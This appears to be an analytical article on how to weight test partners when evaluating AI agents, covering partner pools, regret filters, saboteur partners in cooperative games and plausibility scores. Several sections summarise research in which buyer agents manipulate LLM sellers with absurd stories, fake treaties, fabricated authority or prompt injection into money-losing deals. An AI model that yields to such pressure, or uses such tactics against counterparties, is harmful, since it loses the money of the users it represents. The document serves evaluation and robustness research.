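# Diverse or realistic test partners: how to weight unlikely co-players when evaluating AI agents

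## Test partners and why their mix decides the score

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM), that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation by taking actions such as sending messages, searching databases or placing orders. Many of these tasks involve another party. A purchasing agent deals with sellers, a customer-service agent with customers, and a warehouse robot with robots from a different manufacturer. To find out how well such an agent works and whether it does harm, developers have to test it with another party. Recruiting people for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat, so developers mostly use software to play that role.

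The *agent under test* is the AI agent being evaluated. A *test partner*, or co-player, is another agent, a person or a simulated person that it interacts with during the test, whether friendly or hostile. A *run* is one complete interaction, from the first move to the outcome. The *partner pool* is the set of test partners in an evaluation, together with the share of runs each one receives.

Melting Pot, DeepMind's test suite for agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds, is a pure example of this arrangement. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) builds each test from a "substrate", meaning the map, objects and rules, and a "background population" of co-players that the agents under test have never met. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, so only the co-players are unfamiliar at test time. The score is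 the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the background players. The original paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), defines the background population as a probability distribution from which the test draws co-players. When that distribution is fixed, the game reduces mathematically to one played by the agents under test alone, because averaging over the other players' behaviour makes it part of the world's rules. Changing the background population therefore gives the agents a different game, even on the same map.

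### A score describes a pair

Researchers can measure how much the partner matters by keeping the agent fixed and changing only the other side. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, did this on the τ-bench family of tasks, where one LLM plays a customer and another plays a company's agent, which has to follow company policy and use the company's tools. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks in telecoms, air travel, retail and banking, and used seven models in turn as the customer. The agent's average task score ranged from 0.644 with one customer model to 0.796 with another. In retail alone it ranged from 0.588 to 0.886. In banking it hardly changed (0.412 to 0.458), since the agent did badly there whichever model played the customer. Each customer model played each task only once, so a few points of any gap may be chance, but the 15-point overall gap is hard to explain that way.

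Two test partners can give an agent the same score without testing it in the same way. On the telecoms tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet followed all of its instructions as a customer in 47% of the episodes, against 74% for GPT-4.1-mini. The most common fault across all seven models was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This spares the agent some work, and in successful episodes with such a customer it made about one fewer tool call. The percentages are rough because an LLM judged the customers' conduct using criteria it had written itself. The tool-call comparison is also rough because it relies on the same judge to identify the episodes in which the customer volunteered information.

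Earlier, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that a fixed agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information up front and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. The paper concluded that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers altered a simulated user to give one chosen agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but all three evaluation suites that should have flagged a bad simulator missed the change.

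Results also depend on the partner when agents trade real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), LLM agents traded the personal belongings of 69 employees. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold at an average price of $24.18 to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and $18.63 to another copy of Opus. These are raw averages, so some of the gap may come from differences in the goods sold. For items that sold at least twice across the parallel markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A seller's revenue therefore depends on the buyer as well as the seller's own ability. For this reason, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses a round robin, in which every model bargains with every other in both roles. This design shows, for instance, which models draw their opponents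 into deals that leave those opponents worse off than no deal, a pattern that tests with a single opponent cannot capture.

Evaluators have two ways to separate the agent's effect on the score from the partner's. One is to give every agent the same partners. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TERMS-Bench* that results against another LLM "confound agent competence with counterpart variability", so they replace the LLM counterpart in price negotiations with a fixed set of probabilistic rules. The rules decide every offer, acceptance and walk-away, and an LLM only puts the decisions into words. All 13 LLM agents in the study met the same 1,800 episodes, so differences between their scores come from the agents. How high the scores are still depends on the counterparts the researchers wrote.

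The other way is to compare the agent's result with the best result possible with the same partner. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents that cooperate with strangers, notes that a low team result may mean a poor agent or a weak teammate. The library therefore divides the result by that of the *best response*, the policy that does as well as possible with that particular partner. The gap between the two results is the agent's *regret*. Researchers can usually only approximate the best response, and some agents in the JaxAHT benchmark scored higher than the estimated best response. Both methods make results with a given partner easier to interpret. How much each partner should count is a separate question, and the notation is more useful for that.

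### Pool shares, deployment shares and failure rates

Let b stand for a type of test partner. Three quantities belong to it:

- **q(b)**, the pool share: the fraction of test runs in which the agent meets b;
- **p(b)**, the deployment share: the fraction of interactions in actual use in which it meets b;
- **f(b)**, the failure rate: how often the agent under test fails when it meets b.

The *deployment distribution* is the set of true frequencies p(b) with which the agent will meet each kind of partner b. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, so evaluators have to estimate them.

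The letter b denotes a type of behaviour, which a model's name alone does not determine. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace in which LLM agents bought and sold. It measured the share of the tested sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the item was missing or the seller had overstated its condition. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the share was 13.9% under ordinary instructions and 55.5% under instructions to exploit other traders. With GPT-5.5, it rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. A buying agent that met GPT-5.4 under both sets of instructions would have met two types of seller.

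An *average-case score* is the expected result over a stated distribution of partners. Over the pool it is

A(q) = Σ q(b) f(b),

and over the deployment distribution

A(p) = Σ p(b) f(b),

where the sums run over all types b. A *worst-case score* is the result against the single worst partner, W = max f(b). Lower is better for all three. Multiplying each partner's results by p(b)/q(b), its *importance weight*, converts the first average into the second.

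Most published averages are of the first kind, with equal shares. JaxAHT defines its score as an expectation over a distribution of test teammates and, following common practice, takes that distribution to be uniform. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for testing whether agents can cooperate with partners they have never practised with, also assumes uniform sampling. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) states explicitly that picking the agent with the best average over possible teammates requires knowing who the teammates might be and how probable each one is, but its experiments then assume that all are equally probable.

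Whether to weight test partners equally depends on what the average score is for. TERMS-Bench runs 100 episodes with each of its six families of counterpart in each bargaining situation. Most agents earned their lowest surplus against the adversarial family, which plays hardball and uses pressuring language. Zhang and colleagues chose the families to isolate particular bargaining skills, and equal weights suit that purpose well. But anyone who uses the average to forecast earnings assumes that one in six real counterparts is that hostile.

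### Five sellers, three scores

The numbers in this example are invented. A company lets an agent buy its supplies within a price limit and a set of approved terms, and a run fails if the agent agrees to anything outside them. Evaluators test it with five types of seller, 200 runs each:

- The routine seller quotes a price and delivers.
- The hard bargainer opens high and gives way slowly.
- The confused seller mixes up orders and contradicts earlier messages.
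- The seller with fabricated authority claims a power that does not exist, such as permission from the buyer's own finance director to lift the limit.
- The seller with absurd claims says things like "the law requires every invoice to be paid twice on Wednesdays".

For simplicity, take the failure rates in the table as exact.

| Seller type b | Runs | Pool share q(b) | Deployment share p(b) | Failure rate f(b) | q(b) × f(b) | p(b) × f(b) |
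|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 200 | 20% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard bargainer | 200 | 20% | 25% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Confused | 200 | 20% | 4.5% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.18% |
| Fabricated authority | 200 | 20% | 0.49% | 20% | 4% | 0.098% |
| Absurd claims | 200 | 20% | 0.01% | 50% | 10% | 0.005% |
| **Score** | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | **50%** (worst case) | **15%** (equal weights) | **0.53%** (deployment weights) |

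The same 1,000 runs, 150 of them failures, give a failure rate of 15%, 0.53% or 50%, depending on how the test partners are weighted. The absurd seller accounts for two thirds of the 15% equal-weighted rate but less than a hundredth of the 0.53% deployment-weighted rate. Hard bargainers contribute very little to the equal-weighted rate but nearly half of the deployment-weighted one. If the company makes a million purchases a year, it should expect about 5,300 failures, but a manager who mistook 15% for a forecast would expect 150,000.

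The choice of weights can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose a second agent never falls for fabricated authority or absurd claims and never fails with routine sellers, but fails 4% of the time with hard bargainers and 4% with confused sellers. Under equal weights, its failure rate is 1.6%, compared with 15% for the first agent. Its highest failure rate with any type of partner is also lower, at 4% compared with 50%. But under deployment weights, its failure rate is 1.18%, compared with 0.53% for the first agent, so the company would see more than twice as many failures with the second agent.

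Another weakness of equal weights is that the score depends on how finely the evaluators divide the types. If they split routine sellers into polite and curt ones and give each 200 runs, the first agent's equal-weight score drops from 15% to 12.5%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Deployment weighting avoids this problem because the two kinds of routine seller share the same 70%. The worst-case score also stays the same after the split, though adding a single nastier seller to the pool could raise it.

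A failure rate also treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose the company loses $10 when a hard bargainer wins and $1,000 when a seller with fabricated authority wins. Over 1,000 purchases at deployment frequencies, the expected loss is $25 to hard bargainers and $980 to sellers with fabricated authority. The formulas stay the same, with average cost in place of f(b), but the partner type that matters most changes, because a type too rare to noticeably affect the failure rate can still account for most of the loss.

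### Coverage and frequency

*Coverage* is how much of the range of possible partner behaviour a pool contains, regardless of how often each behaviour occurs. The five-seller pool has wider coverage than a pool of only routine sellers and hard bargainers, even if no absurd seller ever appears in the market. Evaluators who want wide coverage often generate test partners, and some of these are *exotic partners*, whose behaviour is rare or unknown among the partners met in deployment.

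The absurd seller, at one purchase in 10,000, fits that description. Fabricated authority, at about one in 200, is a closer call, and similar frauds certainly occur. Wang and colleagues cite an eBay seller who mailed empty packages, and Facebook Marketplace frauds that relied on fake payment confirmations. Researchers already include such partners in their tests. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents buy on behalf of customers, includes trials against businesses that use psychological persuasion, fake credentials or prompt injection (instructions to the agent hidden in an ordinary message).

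If evaluators draw partners at the frequencies of real use, the plain average of the runs estimates A(p) with no correction, but the agent rarely meets the unlikely partners. In 1,000 runs drawn that way, the chance of meeting no absurd seller is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. The evaluators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of meeting at least one, and the agent would get through half of those meetings unharmed. About five sellers who fabricate authority turn up in 1,000 runs, but in more than a third of such tests the agent fails with none of them. Given the costs above, a test like that would miss the company's largest expected loss. In the same number of runs, the pool with equal shares produces 40 failures with fabricated authority and 100 with absurd claims.

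A diverse pool therefore finds failures efficiently but misstates how common they are, while a realistic pool gets the common cases right but can miss rare ones altogether. In ZSC-Eval, Wang, Zhang and colleagues rightly call diversity necessary for covering the partners an agent will meet in deployment. Their method trains many candidate partners to favour different behaviours, then selects a subset whose best responses differ as much as possible, because the candidates may cluster around a few conventions. This keeps the score from depending on which behaviours the training happens to produce most often, but it doesn't show how common each behaviour is in the world. The method also caps the number of behaviours any one partner can favour, to keep out unusual partners, so the researchers have set the limits of the pool by judgement before any weighting starts.

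An evaluator with a limited number of runs also has to make that judgement. It involves three interdependent choices: which partners to include in the pool, how much weight to give each partner's results, and what claim about the agent the score should support.

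## Failures that generated partners expose, real and artificial

Some failures with generated partners point to a weakness in the agent under test. Others come from how researchers made the partner, and no agent could have avoided them. An evaluator building a partner pool has to tell these apart, because a partner that no agent could work with uses up runs and lowers every agent's score without showing anything about the agents.

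### How a search for diversity produces saboteurs

The problem is easiest to see in cooperative games, where all players share one score. A common test bed is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks fill pots with onions, plate the soup and deliver it. Developers often train agents for such games by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies settle on arbitrary habits, such as always passing onions on the right, and the agent may then not know what to do with a person who passes them on the left. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls such a shared habit a *convention* and aims to generate many of them, so that one agent can practise with them all.

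Sarkar and colleagues measure how different two conventions are by *cross-play*, the score that players from the two conventions get when they play together. If the score is low, the conventions are incompatible, and the new one adds something to the set. Comparing the players' moves works badly, because two cooks who walk different routes to the same pot count as different even though either could replace the other.

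The argument for this measure has a simple mathematical form. Let J(x, y) be the expected score when x plays with y, and let D be the set of conventions that the search has already found. The value of D is the average, over the partners an agent will meet, of the best score that any member of D gets with that partner. Adding a new convention π raises this value by at least

p(π) × [J(π, π) − max J(π, d)],

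where the maximum runs over the conventions d in D, and p(π) is the probability of meeting π at test time. This p is the deployment share from the previous section. The training objective then ignores it and keeps only the part in brackets, so a new partner earns reward for scoring well with itself and loses reward for scoring well with anyone else.

Training can satisfy that objective in a way that nobody wants, which Sarkar and colleagues call a *handshake*. It develops as follows:

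1. The new partner learns to open with an odd move that costs it almost nothing, such as putting a plate down in a strange place.
2. When it plays with its own copy, the copy picks up the plate. The two then cook normally and earn a high score.
3. When it plays with anyone else, the plate stays where it is, which tells the partner that it has met a stranger.
4. Training rewards low scores with strangers, so the partner ruins the game, for example by doing nothing for the rest of it.

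Partners trained to score badly with one another can use their opening move as a signal, which lets them identify a stranger as early as the second time step and then sabotage the game. A player that practises with its copy never sees most of the situations the game allows, so it can learn to behave destructively in them without lowering its self-play score. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, partners that other researchers had trained for low cross-play deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game early. In a cooking game, such partners may all cook the same way after the opening signal, even though the set looks ideal because each one scores well with itself and badly with the rest.

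An agent's failure with a saboteur of this kind provides no evidence about the agent's ability, because success depends on a signal that the agent cannot know and that has nothing to do with the task. If three of ten equally weighted partners are saboteurs, no agent can succeed in more than 70% of its runs, and a difference of 10 percentage points between two agents on the other seven partners shrinks to 7 points in the average. Sarkar and colleagues would not expect to meet such behaviour at test time, so p(π), the factor that the training objective left out, is very low for a saboteur.

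The researchers measured the effect in a toy game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions and must both move every turn. They score when they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so it is a clear sign of sabotage. When the researchers trained a second convention only to score low in cross-play with the first, 16% of the cross-play games ended with a player stepping off. The second convention also scored only 1.6 out of a possible 2.0 with itself, because it wasted some moves on establishing the signal.

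The remedy, *mixed-play*, starts each practice game with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, then switches without notice to self-play for the rest. A saboteur can no longer tell from a missed signal that the other player is a stranger, and sabotage lowers its own reward. With a moderate weight on mixed-play, the second convention never stepped off the line and scored 2.0 with itself. It also did better with a hand-written partner meant to resemble a person (1.38, compared with 1.13 without mixed-play). With twice that weight, it copied the first convention in 24% of games. The designer of a generator therefore has to give up some diversity to get partners that act in good faith, and no setting is right for every game.

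Mixed-play also doesn't remove all sabotage. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) trained eight partners with each of several methods in a task that ends early if a player crosses a boundary, and counted early endings in cross-play as a measure of sabotage. CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' method that uses mixed-play, produced more sabotage than XPM-Sim, a newer method that simulates continuations from every state the players reach in self-play or cross-play. The two methods' partners scored about equally well in self-play.

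A designer can also avoid rewarding test partners for a stranger's failure in the first place. In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues train each partner on the game's own score plus bonuses for chosen behaviours, such as picking up plates. They include the game's score so that a partner that ruins the game also lowers its own reward.

### Best response and regret as a filter

Evaluators can also look for impossible partners after generating them, by asking what the best possible teammate would have achieved. If BR(b) stands for the best response to a partner b, the agent's regret with b is

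R(agent, b) = J(BR(b), b) − J(agent, b).

Regret is also a rule for choosing between agents when the deployment shares are uncertain, but here its only use is to sort partners. If a partner throws away every finished dish, even the best response delivers nothing, so the agent also delivers nothing and its regret is zero.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, describe a small game in which one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both get the same score. Column E gives both players −1 whatever the row. An adversary whose only goal is to lower the row player's score will always choose E. The row player then has zero regret, because no other row would have done better, and it learns nothing. Column D also hurts a row player who has chosen row A, but row B would have done well against it, so the row player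 has positive regret and can learn from its mistake.

The table below applies the definition to five cooks, using invented numbers of dishes delivered per game. The last column shows a shortcut that some researchers use instead of regret.

| Partner | With its own copy | With its best response | With the agent under test | Regret | Own copy minus agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks well, by an unfamiliar convention | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
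| Throws away every finished dish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| Carries onions and does nothing else | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | −7 |
| Cooks well, but sabotages anyone who misses its signal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Measuring regret correctly rules out the cook who throws away the dishes as evidence of a failure. With the idle cook, the agent's regret is only one dish, because it delivers four and even the best teammate could deliver only five by working alone.

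The saboteur in the last row passes the filter. The best response to it is a policy that gives the secret signal and delivers ten dishes, so the agent's regret is the largest in the table even though the agent made no avoidable mistake. This happens because regret compares the agent with someone who knew in advance what this partner wanted. Lauffer and colleagues warn that generating partners by rewarding an adversary for another player's regret can teach the adversary to sabotage that player.

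Researchers have tried to close this gap by measuring regret from more than one point in the game. ROTATE, a partner-generating algorithm in the *JaxAHT* library, calculates regret at each state to reduce the incentive to sabotage. Once the signal has failed and the partner has started to ruin the game, no replacement for the agent could do better, so regret from that point on is zero. Regret at the opening move is still high, so the change weakens the incentive without removing it.

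Lauffer and colleagues instead require that a partner be rational, meaning that its behaviour is a best response to at least one policy the other player might follow. Column D passes this test because it is the best reply to row B. Column E is not the best reply to any row, so it fails. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the requirement does not weaken a test against hostile opponents, because the most damaging opponent for a given agent is by definition playing a best response to it.

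Read literally, though, the condition also allows the saboteur with a secret signal. That partner is a best response to its own copy, because the two play together as well as anyone could and the occasion for sabotage never arises. In practice, Lauffer and colleagues enforce rationality through training. Each partner maximises its own reward alongside a second agent, which steers what the partner learns, and also practises a little with the players it will face later. They report that this prevented sabotage in several popular cooperative games, which is stronger evidence than the definition alone.

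To tell the saboteur from the honest cook with an unfamiliar convention, an evaluator needs to ask whether a policy that doesn't know its partner could have done better. An agent paired with the honest cook can watch where the onions arrive and adapt after losing a dish or two. Watching doesn't help with the saboteur, because the first missed signal ends the game.

### GOAT: regret with a frozen generator

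Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, combine regret with a second safeguard. Their method, GOAT, trains an agent to cooperate with people in Overcooked by repeatedly looking for partners with which it does badly. It starts from 100,000 recorded games between simulated players. From these, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses a game into a short list of numbers and can turn any such list back into a partner's behaviour. They then froze the model. During training, an adversary chooses the list of numbers, the frozen model turns it into a partner P, and P plays one game with its own copy and one with the cooperating agent C. The adversary tries to make

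V(P, P) − V(P, C)

as large as possible, and C tries to make it as small as possible, where V is the expected score of a pair.

Sarkar and colleagues' early partners learned to use handshakes by training on this same difference. On its own, it would reward the saboteur in the table most. The frozen generator guards against this because the adversary can choose only among partners the model can already produce, and the researchers argue that a model that has seen only cooperative play cannot produce a saboteur.

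Partners from such a model can still be useless. Chaudhary and colleagues showed this with an ablation, a rerun with one component changed. They kept the frozen generator but rewarded the adversary only for low scores, as in a worst-case search. The adversary then stayed mostly in one region of the model's range, where partners scored badly with everyone, and one of them stood still in a corner. An agent trained this way did worse than GOAT's agent in tests with a model of human play in the Multi-Strategy Counter kitchen, where players choose between onions and tomatoes. Under the regret objective, the adversary gains nothing by choosing partners that stand in corners, because two of them together deliver nothing and V(P, P) is zero. With that objective, the adversary moved on to new regions as the agent learned to handle the old ones.

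Here V(P, P) replaces the best response's score. This shortcut never exceeds the true regret, because a partner's best response does at least as well with it as its own copy does, but it can fall far below. For example, two copies of the onion carrier in the table never serve a dish, yet one of them with a good teammate helps deliver ten. The true regret is 3, but the shortcut gives −7, so GOAT's adversary has no reason to choose such a partner. An evaluator who used the shortcut as a filter would discard specialists along with impossible partners. JaxAHT includes scripted specialists of this sort among its Overcooked test partners, and people sometimes divide kitchen work that way too.

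The researchers also tested GOAT with 40 people recruited online. Each person played six rounds in random order, one with GOAT's agent and one with each of five agents from earlier methods. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT's agent scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In a second kitchen, Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of two of the earlier methods. The researchers suspect that all three were close to the maximum score there.

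The smallest reported p-value is around 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which the final scores of 40 people could hardly produce. The tests may have treated many observations of the same player as independent, so the 38% is more informative than the significance level. Practising with partners selected by regret helped the agent work with people, but this is only indirect evidence about the partners. They may not have behaved like people, especially as the generator had learned from simulated players.

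### What a solvable partner leaves open

To approximate the best response to a test partner, JaxAHT usually trains a separate agent with that partner alone for 10 million time steps. It then pairs every trained agent with every partner and records the highest score achieved with each partner. For a few simple scripted partners, the researchers could write an optimal teammate by hand, so the best score is exact.

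These estimates tend to be too low. The researchers think some benchmark agents beat them because those agents had practised with varied partners and could transfer what they learned, while a specialist had to learn everything from one partner, who might be hard to learn with. For the benchmark scores, they raised each estimate to the best result any agent had achieved. They also suggest estimating the best response by starting from a generally capable agent instead of training a new one from scratch.

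The error matters when evaluators use the estimate to discard partners, because an estimate close to zero can mean either that nobody could work with the partner or that the specialist failed to find out how. Evaluators who drop every partner with a low estimate may lose some of the most demanding honest ones. An estimate that is too low also makes the agent under test look closer to the ideal than it is. Trying several strong agents before discarding a partner reduces both problems, though it can't prove that no better teammate exists.

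Even a perfect estimate of regret wouldn't show whether anyone will ever meet the partner. A cook might serve soup only after the other player has walked three times around the kitchen. This partner has a best response, and an agent that doesn't walk around the kitchen has high regret with it. Because the calculation doesn't use p(b), regret can show that an agent could have done better with a given partner, but not that the partner belongs in a forecast.

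An experiment by Sarkar and colleagues gives some idea of how much generated conventions can differ from the ones people use. They generated eight conventions with mixed-play, trained an agent that knew all eight, and had 25 people play with it and with three other agents. A classifier then matched each situation that arose between the people and the agent to the convention that fitted best. Of the 5,000 situations, 2,349 fitted one convention with a probability above 50%. Half of these matched the first convention, which was ordinary self-play, a quarter matched the third, and 15% matched the eighth. Two others had about 5% each, and the remaining three had none. Mixed-play had trained those three to act in good faith, but a pool with equal shares would still use three eighths of its runs on them. The sample is small and covers one kitchen. The classifier could also choose only among the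 eight conventions, so it could not identify human habits outside them.

Partners described in words have a similar problem. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) have an LLM write descriptions of how a partner behaves, then turn each description into a program that plays the game. Their measure of diversity is the average distance between the descriptions after each is converted into a vector. They note that diverse nonsense would score well on this measure, so they generate many more candidates than they need and have the LLM keep the best, judged partly on whether a real player might plausibly behave that way. This precaution is sensible in a cooking game, but some of the nonsense may be worth keeping when the agent under test is itself a language model.

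### Absurd buyers and real losses

In Microsoft Research's simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proved nearly immune to hand-designed prompt injections. Asking an LLM to invent new negotiating tactics mostly produced familiar ones, such as opening with an extreme price or appealing to authority. To get less familiar ones, Microsoft Research's *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, May 2026) gave an LLM a Wikipedia article and a description of the market, and asked it to build tactics out of the article. About 2,500 articles yielded roughly 12 tactics each, or 30,000 in all.

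The articles covered subjects far from trade, such as Soviet history and climate science. The one on activation functions, which are mathematical functions used in neural networks, led to a buyer who says its payment algorithm has hit a "vanishing gradient" and can't go above $3. The one on Aboriginal Australians describes how rising seas cut people off from the mainland, and led to a buyer who tells the seller that the waters are rising and offers its money as a rescue boat. Another buyer cites a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price of a bean at $2.

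The researchers tested the tactics in a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. The buyer has $30 and values a bean at $8, so both gain from any price between $4 and $8. They bargain for five turns, and can make an offer, accept one or walk away. GPT-5 played the buyer, with one tactic at a time in its instructions, and three models took turns as the seller. A deal counted as a loss if it left an agent worse off than walking away, which for the seller means any price below $4. A seller that walks away keeps beans worth $40, while one that accepts the imaginary treaty and sells all ten beans at $2 ends up with $20.

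Over thousands of rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of interactions, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. In an earlier set of 1,000 rounds in which GPT-5 played itself without special tactics, every deal benefited both sides. Conversations were also more varied with the tactics, and a measure of how much their wording overlaps fell from 0.85 to 0.47.

These failures differ from failing with a saboteur in Overcooked, where no rule protects a cook from secret signals. The seller can refuse any offer, so the best result it can get with any of these buyers is at least $40, and every losing deal leaves it with positive regret. It also doesn't need to know anything about the buyer in advance, because never selling below $4 prevents the loss with all 30,000 tactics.

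The buyers also gain from their tactics, whereas a saboteur in a cooperative game ruins its own score along with its partner's, which is one reason to doubt that anyone would behave like that. A buyer who invents a treaty gets beans worth $8 for $2. That buyer is rational by Lauffer and colleagues' test, because citing the treaty is a best response to a seller who believes in it. If the tactic works, people have a motive to use it, even if nobody has yet.

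It is less certain how much of the loss is due to the absurdity. The baseline buyers had no tactics, while the whimsical buyers were told to push for a low price and given a strange story to use. A fair comparison would need buyers who push just as hard with ordinary arguments. Huang and colleagues observed that the sellers resisted familiar tactics, either by holding their price or by naming the trick in their reasoning, but did not report a loss rate against those tactics. If GPT-5's underlying loss rate without the tactics had also been 0.5%, the chance of no losses in 1,000 baseline rounds would have been about 0.7%, so the tactics probably did make a difference for that model. Qwen3-4B has no baseline. A model that small may lose money to ordinary buyers as well, so some of the 17.1% could be due to general incompetence.

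Huang and colleagues suggest that strange stories work because training data reflect the tricks that work on people, human raters judge what counts as a threat, and human testers try the attacks they can think of. A tactic that would fool hardly anyone rarely appears at any of these stages, so the model has no learned response to it, and a helpful model tends to engage with the story. This would fit other cases where capable systems fail against opponents that people find easy, as when strong Go programs lose to an adversary that amateurs can beat. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it may simply be that among 30,000 different ways of putting pressure on the price, some would work whatever their subject.

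Huang and colleagues say that losing money on one in 200 transactions would be a serious risk for an agent managing someone's bank account, but that rate is an average over the generated pool. If one counterparty in 1,000 used such a tactic, the agent would lose money this way about once in 200,000 transactions.

The average may also understate the danger from someone trying to exploit the agent. GPT-5's 0.5% could come from about 150 tactics that work every time or from 30,000 that each work once in 200 attempts. In the first case, a buyer who discovers one of the 150 can beat the agent every time. The published rates don't distinguish between these cases, but evaluators could do so by rerunning each successful tactic many times, which would take little compute because so few succeeded.

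People do make claims like these to AI agents. Huang and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* story about an AI system that ran a vending machine. Journalists persuaded it to buy a PlayStation "for marketing purposes", asked for free snacks for a company event and showed it fabricated official documents. The system gave away snacks and accepted deals at a loss. Huang and colleagues say that a human seller would have dismissed the requests. The case shows that AI agents meet such partners in deployment, but not how often, since the journalists may have pushed harder than ordinary customers would. Their pretexts were also less absurd than an imaginary coffee treaty, and closer to those of the previous section's seller with fabricated authority than to those of the one with absurd claims.

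Huang and colleagues promised a further release to measure whether agents can resist such attacks. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* may be that release, although it isn't presented that way. It tests GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as agents that arrange a meeting or buy a product for a user. The other party is always Gemini 3 Flash. The main score is the share of the available value that the agent secures for its user, from 0 for the other party's ideal outcome to 1 for the user's.

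In one part of the benchmark, the other party tries to manipulate the agent, using either carefully designed or whimsical strategies. When scheduling meetings, three of the four models, all but Claude Sonnet 4.6, rarely refused to deal with such a party, and their scores fell substantially. In the marketplace, the models refused more often, and those that went ahead scored about as badly as they did with ordinary sellers. This last result is hard to interpret because ordinary sellers already took nearly all the available value, so scores had little room to fall.

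Microsoft reports the designed and the whimsical strategies together, so the benchmark doesn't show how often newer models give in to absurd claims. The 2026 loss rates were measured on three older models, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a rerun of the coffee-bean test on newer ones.

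## Measuring how plausible a test partner is

Sarkar and colleagues generated eight cooking conventions, three of which matched nothing that people did in the kitchen. The researchers learned this only after they had trained the partners and recruited 25 players. Evaluators would like to identify such partners earlier by scoring each one's plausibility. *Plausibility* is how likely a given partner is to occur in deployment, as scored by some stated method. The definition includes the method because nobody can look up the deployment share p(b) of a newly generated partner. Every method measures a stand-in for p(b), and two stand-ins can give the same partner different scores. An implausible partner can also spoil a test directly, since the model may notice that it is being evaluated.

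### Likelihood under a model of human play

Where people have already played a game, researchers can record them and train a model to predict a person's next move from the current situation, a technique called *behavioural cloning*. As Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) recount in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Carroll and colleagues used it in 2019 to build a "human proxy" for Overcooked, so that an agent could practise with a partner that hesitates and makes mistakes. The same kind of model can score a partner. Let h(a | s) be the probability that the model gives to move a in situation s. If partner b makes T moves in a game, its score is the average

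L(b) = (1/T) × Σ log h(a | s),

where the sum runs over those moves. A score near zero means that the model expected most of what the partner did.

The average log probability of a partner's moves can hide a single very unlikely move. Suppose a game has 400 moves, with invented probabilities. A cook whose every move has probability 0.3 scores −1.20. If one of those moves is instead a saboteur's secret signal, with probability 0.001, the score drops only to −1.22. If the saboteur then stands still for the rest of the game, and the model gives standing still a probability of 0.6 because people often wait for the soup, the score rises to −0.53, which makes the saboteur look more human than the honest cook. Evaluators can check the least likely single move as well as the average. They can also compare the score with the range that real games receive, and treat a partner as suspect if its score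 is above or below that range.

A cloned model also learns only from situations that the recorded players reached. If a partner steers the game into a new situation, the model's probabilities are guesses, and so is the score. Simmons and colleagues point out that recordings are expensive, and describe an alternative by Laidlaw and Dragan. It assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better courses of action more often than worse ones but not every time, and derives a distribution over plausible ways of playing from that. This replaces the recordings with an assumption about motive, which doesn't hold for a fraudster who wants something other than the game's official score. GOAT uses recorded games more bluntly, with a frozen generator that excludes any partner it cannot produce.

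### Distance to the nearest real person

An evaluator can measure how far a partner lies from the closest real example without modelling behaviour. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative check of this sort in *Persona Generators*, on partners they had built for diversity. A *persona* is a written description of a person for an LLM to play. Most simulated populations aim to match the average user, and Paglieri and colleagues argue that this gives a false sense of robustness, because rare users with extreme behaviour cause the critical failures.

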